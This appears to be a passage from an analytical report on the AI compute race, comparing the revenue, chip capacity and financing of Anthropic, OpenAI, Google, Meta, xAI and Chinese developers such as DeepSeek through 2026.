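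OpenAI replied in the memo that this caution "looks less like discipline" than like underestimating demand. Anthropic had indeed underestimated it. According to Audience Intelligence, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. An 80-fold annual rate is roughly a tripling in three months.

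### Anthropic catches up in revenue

Both companies usually report annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end. OpenAI's was still more than twice as large at the end of 2025.

| Annualised revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
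| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | over $20 billion |
| February–April 2026 | over $30 billion (April) | over $25 billion (February) |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | $68 billion (third-quarter average) | about $50 billion |

On these figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the spring, around the time of the memo. But the two companies count sales differently (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's $50 billion becomes about $70 billion.

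The two companies were therefore roughly level in September. The same adjustment would raise OpenAI's August figure to about $56 billion, so Anthropic was probably ahead over the summer by either method. Anthropic closed a more than twofold gap in revenue within a year, despite having less compute.

You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's surge came from coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own. These became good enough for many more customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had more compute at the time, but businesses wanted Anthropic's product. OpenAI responded by concentrating on coding tools and business customers, and its revenue roughly tripled in the year to August.

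OpenAI's growth then reportedly stopped. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports, citing anonymous sources, that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's own expectations. OpenAI says that it is growing rapidly and that revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. Still, missing a sales target because customers disliked a new model would not normally indicate a shortage of compute.

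### A lead of less than three months

The memo's figures for the end of 2025 give OpenAI a compute lead of 1.9 to 1.4, or about 36 percent. With compute growing fourfold a year, the ratio-to-months formula gives

12 × ln(1.9/1.4) / ln(4) ≈ 2.6 months

A difference of half a gigawatt is expensive, and Epoch AI judged Anthropic "almost certainly well behind" in 2025. But a lag of two and a half months is shorter than the usual gap between flagship models, and a rival can easily make it up with a better training method or choice of product.

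Anthropic's compute spending has also grown faster than OpenAI's. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If capacity followed spending, OpenAI's lead would shrink by a quarter each year and disappear in early 2027.

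OpenAI still spends more in total. It committed about $50 billion for 2026, while Anthropic spent roughly $22 billion in the first nine months. But Anthropic's spending was well above what either company seems to have expected. In April, the two together planned to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models, according to *The great compute crunch* (Whizy Kim, 2026). After OpenAI's $50 billion, that would have left about $15 billion for Anthropic.

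The gap in research compute may have been smaller still. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, or a little under one gigawatt at the end of the year. Anthropic probably used a larger share. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If at least two-thirds of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to research at the end of 2025, it had about as much research compute as OpenAI. This estimate is rough because the companies may classify their costs differently, but similar research compute would explain why OpenAI's larger total did not give it better models.

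The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available comparison of the models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that five-point lead equals about four months of progress. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's clear lead lasted about a week.

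A tie on the index did not produce equal sales. Forlini describes early testers who disliked GPT-6.2, including one who preferred Anthropic's older Opus 5.5 for coding. Customers evidently care about qualities the index doesn't measure, which further weakens the link between compute and revenue.

### How Anthropic bought its compute

OpenAI's forecast for Anthropic began to look too low within two weeks. In the week of the memo, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. Anthropic then committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Together, the two deals matched the roughly 8 gigawatts OpenAI had identified for itself.

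In late 2025 Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. By September 2026 reporters had counted agreements worth up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic, which had criticised others for overspending, nearly tripled its spending plans in nine months.

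Several of Anthropic's suppliers had reasons to favour another developer. Google develops competing models, and Microsoft is OpenAI's oldest and largest backer, yet both rent chips to Anthropic. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, leases Anthropic capacity at the Colossus data centre. An early buyer can keep rivals short of computing power only if chip owners refuse to deal with them, and these owners chose to earn rental income from Anthropic instead.

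Anthropic did not have the money to build this much itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. About $35 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. The arrangement works as follows:

1. A company set up for the purpose borrows from investors and buys the chips.
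2. Anthropic leases the chips from it for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.
4. The investors behind the other $4.5 billion have no such protection, and get their money back last.

Investors without Broadcom's guarantee charge 8.5 percent interest. Most of the guaranteed debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent. The difference on that $24 billion is $660 million a year, although part of it reflects the order in which investors are repaid rather than the guarantee. Broadcom takes the risk because it earns money from every additional chip. Google plays a similar role for another $15.2 billion of debt, which funds five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.

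Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. That seems right for Anthropic, whose business was growing very fast and whose suppliers were willing to guarantee its debts. It would be much less true of a company with no revenue. Even for Anthropic, investors wanted a guarantee on most of the money.

Revenue was a second source of money. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A developer with that margin can outbid almost anyone for chips and borrow what it cannot pay upfront.

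The risk Amodei warned about remains, and Anthropic now bears much of it. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud commitments in it, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of this regardless of how much its customers use, but many customers can leave at short notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion in future business with Anthropic.

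A week later, an amended filing raised the total to more than $895 billion, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*. Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, and attributes it largely to computing costs. Those costs cannot be the main reason, since they were less than $10 billion and revenue was $17 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's operating loss of $13.5 billion in one quarter exceeded all the operating losses in Anthropic's history. Most of Anthropic's net loss must therefore have come from outside its ordinary business.

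### What the shortage cost Anthropic

OpenAI was right that Anthropic had too little compute in the spring of 2026. Tae Kim found that Claude often stopped working because too many people were using it. Whizy Kim describes heavy users of AI services who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their workdays around when the limits reset. OpenAI also pointed investors to the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that a lack of capacity might explain why Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected companies. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model was skilled at hacking, and both explanations could be true.

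Buying late was expensive. In August Anthropic signed contracts worth about $80 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Lambda and Nscale, for at least 460 megawatts over six years. If the final capacity is close to that minimum, the price is about $29 million per megawatt a year, roughly two to three times Dylan Patel's figure for the basic cost.

The lost sales may have cost more than the high prices. Parekh, in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (2026), reports an estimate for a Louisiana site with 245 megawatts of usable compute. Opening it one month early could bring Anthropic an extra $1.3 billion or more in revenue, against about $200 million in chip rental. At that rate, the half-gigawatt gap between the two companies at the end of 2025 would have been worth about $2.7 billion a month. That is as much as Anthropic's entire revenue in the first half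 of 2026, so the estimate is surely too high for an addition this large. It also assumes that every chip serves paying customers, but even a quarter of that amount would be a serious loss.

Some of the shortage was Anthropic's choice. It was spending about four times as much on research compute as on serving customers, and it could have moved some chips from research to customers. It kept them on research to protect its future models, which left customers waiting. Enough customers accepted the wait that its annualised revenue more than doubled between early April and the end of July, during the worst of the shortage. If the flywheel had worked as OpenAI described, many of those customers should have been moving to OpenAI.

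OpenAI did not fully escape the compute shortage either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the whole industry was buying too little compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were expected to make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year.

### Whether OpenAI's contracts could still tell after 2027

Most of OpenAI's planned capacity does not exist yet, so 2026 is an incomplete test of whether a compute lead lasts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that by the end of April OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts in the United States, a goal it had originally set for 2029. The newsletter Measured AI projects considerably more capacity for Anthropic than OpenAI did in its memo.

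| Gigawatts | OpenAI's plan | Anthropic, by OpenAI's estimate | Anthropic, by Measured AI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | – | 3–4 | 5 |
| 2027 | low double digits | 7–8 | 9.5 |
| 2028 | – | – | over 15 |
| 2030 | 30 | – | – |

If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, its lead over Anthropic would have grown from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold by OpenAI's own estimate of Anthropic's capacity, but shrunk to 1.3-fold by the newer estimate. Even by the newer estimate, the difference would have grown from 0.5 to 2.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's claim that the gap is widening can therefore be true in gigawatts even if the ratio is falling. The ratio matters more for capability, because each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of compute.

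OpenAI has a better case for a lasting lead at the end of the decade. If it reaches 30 gigawatts in 2030 and Anthropic stays at about 15, OpenAI will have twice the compute. When compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold lead amounts to six months. But going from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts in five years requires power capacity to grow by only about 74 percent a year. Even if chips keep improving as they did in 2024 and 2025, total compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, and a twofold lead would amount to ten months. By then a follower would also have to wait for very large data centres to be built before it could catch up.

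For that to happen, Anthropic would have to stop signing contracts, which it shows no sign of doing. The gap looks somewhat smaller when measured in dollars. OpenAI raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Anthropic's commitments total $895 billion, but only about $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030. Through 2030, OpenAI therefore plans to spend about 1.7 times what Anthropic has already committed.

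OpenAI may also struggle to carry out its plan. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. It has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. But its plan assumes that its revenue will grow fast, and Anthropic has just raised $81 billion from its share sale.

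### Catching the leader and joining the leading group

Anthropic's 2023 forecast might mean that nobody would catch the leading company. But Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural and was not in the lead itself, so it may have meant only that newcomers would be unable to join the leading group.

The evidence counts against the claim that nobody can catch the leader. OpenAI had more compute and revenue than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic matched its revenue within a year. A defender could answer that Anthropic was writing about the cycles after 2026, which have barely begun. But if an early lead makes the next one larger, OpenAI's advantage should already have been growing during 2026. Instead, Anthropic's compute spending grew faster, and the top score on the Capabilities Index went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to a tie.

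In its memo, OpenAI made the same kind of claim about a single rival. It correctly identified a compute shortage that lost Anthropic sales, but wrongly assumed that the shortage would do little to increase Anthropic's capacity. Rapidly growing demand can cause a shortage, but it also brings in revenue and attracts lenders, and that money can fund enough new capacity to end the shortage.

The claim about newcomers has held up much better. In 2023 Anthropic thought it could build a leading model for $1 billion over 18 months. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much on compute about every nine days. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 and are taking about a third of what comes online in 2026. A new company would have to bid against them for chips without their revenue, and ask lenders for tens of billions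 of dollars without their record of growth.

When Anthropic began its major expansion, it already had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity, a leading model and several of the world's largest technology companies as suppliers, so it was never an outsider in this sense. Its success shows that a close second can catch up, but is little evidence of whether a company starting with a hundredth of the compute could do the same.

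## Google, Meta and xAI: what the largest chip owners gained

Anthropic caught up with OpenAI by renting chips, some of them from companies that train competing models. Those companies are a harder test of the claim that compute secures a lead. At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI chips than anyone else, Meta owned more than OpenAI used, and xAI had twice set the record for the largest AI data centre. A year later, Google was close to the best models, and Meta and xAI were further behind.

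### Who held the world's compute

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.7 million was therefore 11 to 15 percent of the total running.

| Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 | |
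| --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned | 71% |
| Google, owned | about 25% |
| Meta, owned | about 10% |
| OpenAI, used | 10–15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, used | 20–30% |
| Five leading developers together, used | probably under 50% |

The 71 percent ownership share, also from Epoch AI, is up from 63 percent in early 2024, so concentration is rising. Use is less concentrated than ownership. The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the higher world total and 51 percent of the lower one.

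The OpenAI estimate is the firmest because the company disclosed its electric power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the gigawatts into 1.74 million chips, using estimates of which chips Nvidia was selling each year and how much power each one draws. A check based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million.

Google DeepMind discloses nothing comparable, so its estimate takes more steps:

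5.0 million owned × 0.69 installed × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million

The 0.46 is mostly an informed guess. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35 percent of the half that serves Google's cloud business, mainly to answer business customers' requests, and 57 percent of the other half. The combined share could plausibly be from 32 to 67 percent.

### Google: a quarter of the world's chips

About three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin on them, so an hour of computing probably costs DeepMind less than half what it costs OpenAI.

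But Google has other profitable uses for its chips. Its cloud business took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 82 percent more than a year earlier, and much of that growth came from rent paid by other frontier developers. Search, advertising, maps and translation also run on AI chips. A chip that goes to DeepMind cannot earn money from any of these, so Google's managers repeatedly have to decide how much of that income to give up.

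DeepMind still got a lot of computing power for research. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Because DeepMind's chips cost less, Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may well have had more research compute than OpenAI that year. It is therefore hard to blame Google's troubles in 2026 on a shortage of research chips.

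Google's standing has risen and fallen several times. In 2023, Google's leaders, worried that ChatGPT threatened the search business, merged the company's two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind and promised the new group "the computational resources of Google", according to The Business Engineer. The first Gemini models came out that December and roughly matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. By November 2025 Google had caught up. Pesce, in *And Then There Were Two*, calls Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world at the time, and the model alarmed OpenAI enough that the company declared a "code red".

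Then Google fell back again. Gemini 3.5 Flash disappointed users, and Google quietly cancelled the larger 3.5 Pro. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up running DeepMind and became its chairman. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist who had started Google's TPU programme, left to found a company and took three other senior researchers with him. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes serious management problems at the laboratory. SemiAnalysis, in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, blamed the decline on departures from the reinforcement-learning teams and poor allocation of compute. It concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of matching the best models again "have dropped to zero".

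This forecast proved wrong in less than eight weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google's new model scored 53 on the company's index of general ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. Google released Argon to everyone on 13 October. Argon generated 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, so Google may have matched Astra partly by using more compute on each answer. At standard prices, Argon also costs about a fifth more per task.

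Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since said that DeepMind gets first claim on the company's compute, and that the cloud business loses revenue as a result. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) reports that he gave no figures. He also said that Google's present supply reflects decisions he made in 2024. Even the largest owner cannot quickly add chips when it finds it needs more. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Google had to limit Meta's use of Gemini because Google was short of capacity.

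### Meta: money for chips and people

Meta was a serious competitor in 2024. It trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, using about twice the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and released the model's parameters for anyone to download. Late that year it finished a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the next generation of Llama.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many developers, who found the two released models weaker than Meta's test scores had led them to expect. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, which made people distrust the scores. Meta trained a much larger model, Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s, but never released it. The company had three times that many chips in a single cluster, so a lack of hardware is unlikely to explain these problems.

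Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by spending far more. Meta paid $15 billion in a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and it offered leading researchers enormous pay packages. Zuckerberg promised the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta already owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but it also reportedly signed $47 billion of cloud contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius.

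Analysts estimated in mid-2025 that Meta used 50 to 60 percent of its chips to run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each user sees, rather than for language models. These systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year, and Meta credits them with much of a 30 percent rise in the time people spend watching videos on Instagram. A new language model would have to be very successful to earn as much from the same chips.

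Meta had recovered somewhat by the summer of 2026. According to Tencent News, SemiAnalysis rated Google's stopgap model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, below Meta's Muse Spark and expected Meta to overtake Google by the end of the year. Gemini 4 made that much less likely. When Artificial Analysis put Google back among the top three developers, the other two were OpenAI and Anthropic, not Meta. Meta's heavy use of Gemini also suggests that it lacked a leading model of its own. In June, Google's limit on that use reportedly delayed some of Meta's projects, and Meta told its staff to use fewer tokens.

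### xAI: the fastest builder becomes a landlord

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals began, and tried to catch up by building faster than anyone else. The first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, near Memphis, were running by September 2024, and another 100,000 by February 2025. Each step set a world record for a single AI data centre. According to Epoch AI, a site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic took the record in June 2025. Since Colossus 1 opened, the record has doubled about every seven months, so being first to build at a given size gives only a brief advantage.

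xAI's Grok 4 model did get the best scores on several difficult tests in July 2025. The company opened the first part of Colossus 2 that autumn and the second by April 2026. By November Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in the world, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes. But Grok did not win anything like the business demand that Claude had.

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI, agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Later, Google, which had a quarter of the world's AI compute and many times as much as SpaceX, agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October, and the start-up Reflection AI agreed to rent a smaller number for $150 million a month. Together these leases bring in about $28 billion a year.

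High rents may explain why SpaceX was willing to supply its competitors. xAI spent about $6 billion on Colossus in 2024, and Anthropic pays two and a half times that every year, although its lease also covers some newer chips. Google's rent is about $4.50 an hour for each H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI estimates that Meta paid about $1.34 under the long contracts it signed in 2025. SpaceX would have had to earn a great deal from Grok to justify keeping the chips for it.

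SpaceX has kept developing models. After the Anthropic lease, its AI division still had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025. It also bought Cursor, a widely used coding tool, and the two teams now develop models together. The purchase gave xAI customers and experience that another data centre could not have provided, in the market where Anthropic had grown fastest.

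### Three developers with the same start

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI group, Anthropic and xAI had about the same amount of compute at the end of 2024, which makes it easier to compare companies that own their chips with companies that rent them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 3.8× |
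| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5× |
| Meta | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 4.0× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 5.7× |
| xAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 3.0× |

The differences between the last three in 2024 are well within the margins of error. Anthropic was the only one of them that owned almost no chips and had no rich parent company, yet two years later it had a leading model and was renting xAI's first data centre. Its compute grew fastest, but much of that growth came after investors and customers had seen what its models could do. Its success seems to have caused its growth in compute at least as much as the reverse.

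The causes of the difference are harder to establish. Products clearly mattered, since revenue from Anthropic's coding agents paid for more chips. Data probably mattered too, but outsiders know little about what each company trains on. Meta's experience suggests that a company can spend money to hire famous researchers quickly without quickly building a leading laboratory.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports data showing that DeepMind was losing top researchers to rivals. But FutureSearch cites Mike Frantzen's analysis of 157 model releases and 171 personnel moves, in which developers that lost more senior people went on to build better models than comparable developers. Frantzen's explanation is that everyone recruits from the most successful developers. If so, departures are partly a sign of past success, and the analysis cannot show that they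 do no harm. Gemini 4 does not show whether they do harm either, because its team must have done most of the work before Dean and the others left.

The effects of management and compute are also hard to separate. SemiAnalysis accused Google of allocating its chips badly, which would leave its AI laboratory short of useful compute even if the company has plenty. According to Long Yue of Wallstreetcn, Pichai has argued that some scarcity helps researchers by pushing them towards more efficient methods. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but Meta's unreleased Behemoth shows that spare chips do not prevent an expensive mistake.

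Owning chips helped all three companies survive their failures. Google could cancel a flagship model and release a better one later, Meta could start again with a new team, and SpaceX could rely partly on income from renting out its chips. A start-up with no chips and no other business might not have had a second chance.

### Could the leaders buy up the supply?

These cases weaken the claim that whoever has the most chips will have the best models. A stronger argument for monopoly remains, which is that the developer with the best models will get the most chips. A developer that earns more from each chip than its rivals can outbid them, and companies with weaker models make more money by renting their chips to it than by using them, as in the Colossus lease. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most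 likely cause.

Epoch AI's projection, in which OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20 to about 80 percent of the world's compute within five years, shows how far this could go. Because their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, it grows a third faster than the total, and after t years they have

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years. To keep it rising at this rate, the two companies need a growing fraction of all new chips. If the world adds twice its starting total during a year and the companies add three times theirs, a starting share of s requires them to take 1.5s of the new supply.

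| Year | Share at the end of the year | Fraction of that year's new chips they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 84% | 95% |

The first year looks realistic, since Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are already taking about a third of new compute. The later years look much less realistic, because by the fifth the two companies would be buying or renting nearly every AI chip in the world, and in the sixth they would need more chips than the industry made.

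More recent figures shorten the timetable. If the world's total settles at the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for newly sold chips, and the two companies keep quadrupling, they would need 40 percent of new chips in the first year, 64 percent in the second and slightly more than all of them in the third. In that third year they would have to slow down, however much money they had, unless other users gave up their existing chips.

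Cost would probably slow the two leaders first. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Once the two leaders use most of the supply, they can quadruple their compute only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI calculates that, even with chips getting cheaper, annual spending would have to more than double every year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, which is feasible only if AI makes the world economy grow much faster. Slower growth in compute would not by itself reduce the leaders' share, but to keep increasing that share they would have to pay for most of a trillion-dollar industry.

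Other owners can also refuse to sell. Long contracts tie up much of the existing stock, and the chips that are easiest to rent will go first. If Google kept the half of its compute outside its cloud business, and Meta kept everything it owned, they would be holding back about 22 percent of the world's compute at their present shares. OpenAI and Anthropic could then reach at most 78 percent, even if nobody else used any AI chips.

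Google looks able to defend its share. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025. Some of those chips are for Anthropic, but Google decides how many. It can keep more whenever it thinks DeepMind's use of them is worth more than the rent from a cloud customer, and Pichai says Google is already giving up cloud revenue to do this.

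Smaller companies are in a weaker position long before anyone reaches 80 percent. Pichai said in October 2026 that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. Still, smaller companies can gain a lot of compute even as their share of the total shrinks. In the five-year illustration, compute would grow nearly 50-fold for everyone outside the two leaders and about 1,000-fold for the leaders.

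## DeepSeek and others with a tenth of the compute

Meta had many chips but did not build a leading model, while the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek is the best known of the Chinese companies because its R1 model set off a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025.

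### DeepSeek-R1 and the $5.6 million

OpenAI announced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. R1 was about level with o1 in mathematics and somewhat weaker on science questions. The Next Web (2026) reports that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025.

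Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4×10^24 arithmetic operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later reinforcement learning added little. Part of any saving came from DeepSeek training its model later. GPT-4o came out eight months before R1, and if better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, eight months of progress would cut it roughly in half. The remaining factor of five would have to come from something else.

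In its technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1, DeepSeek valued the chip rental for the final training run at $5.6 million. Many people took this as the cost of building R1, but it leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research compute behind V3 cost $24 million to $47 million. A fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final runs of all its released models.

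DeepSeek was still remarkably efficient, and R1 was no fluke. Epoch AI lists training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3×10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0×10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 | 147 |
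| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6×10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute, though Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-5 is a better comparison, with about 16 times the training compute of V3.2 and a score three or four points higher, four months earlier. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and all the scores have margins of error of several points.

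### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the answers of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become three times as efficient, the gap remains tenfold.

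A follower short of compute has a reason to look for savings. One place to find them is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it. In a text of 100,000 tokens, there are about 5 billion pairs to compare. If the model instead picks out the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one, it has about 200 million pairs to compare in full, 25 times fewer, though picking them also takes some computation. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, who credits Chinese developers with cutting these calculations by an order of magnitude. Burke thinks they found the method because they could not just use more chips, as American developers did at first.

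A follower can also take more risks. If an unusual design fails in a small training run, the developer loses much less than it would in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so leaders may stick to designs they trust.

The leaders have bigger advantages, however. They can run more experiments and test whether a method still works at large scale, which matters because some methods save more compute in bigger models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that companies with more compute probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. That looks right for the largest advances, since transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek's inventions also reached its rivals quickly because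 it published them.

### Copying the leaders' methods

A developer that copies others doesn't have to find out for itself what doesn't work. Researchers change employers and talk to each other, and a released model shows everyone that a certain result is possible. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. According to a rumour that Epoch AI finds plausible, Anthropic built one about two weeks after the announcement.

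In a well-documented case from biology, a small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with about half the training compute. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not the details, and built its own program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

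Copying also takes time. A developer that learned every detail of a leader's model on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably would not do if they could learn what they needed from the leaders' models.

Economists who study such spillovers in other industries consider them important, but the effects they measure are modest. In one estimate, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Effects on market value don't translate directly into compute, but this estimate gives no reason to expect copying to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

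The leaders copy too. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its open-weight models, usually with a detailed paper, while OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their best models. A leader may therefore learn more from a follower's release than the follower learns from the leader's. Copying keeps followers in the race but does little to change the ratio between them and the leaders.

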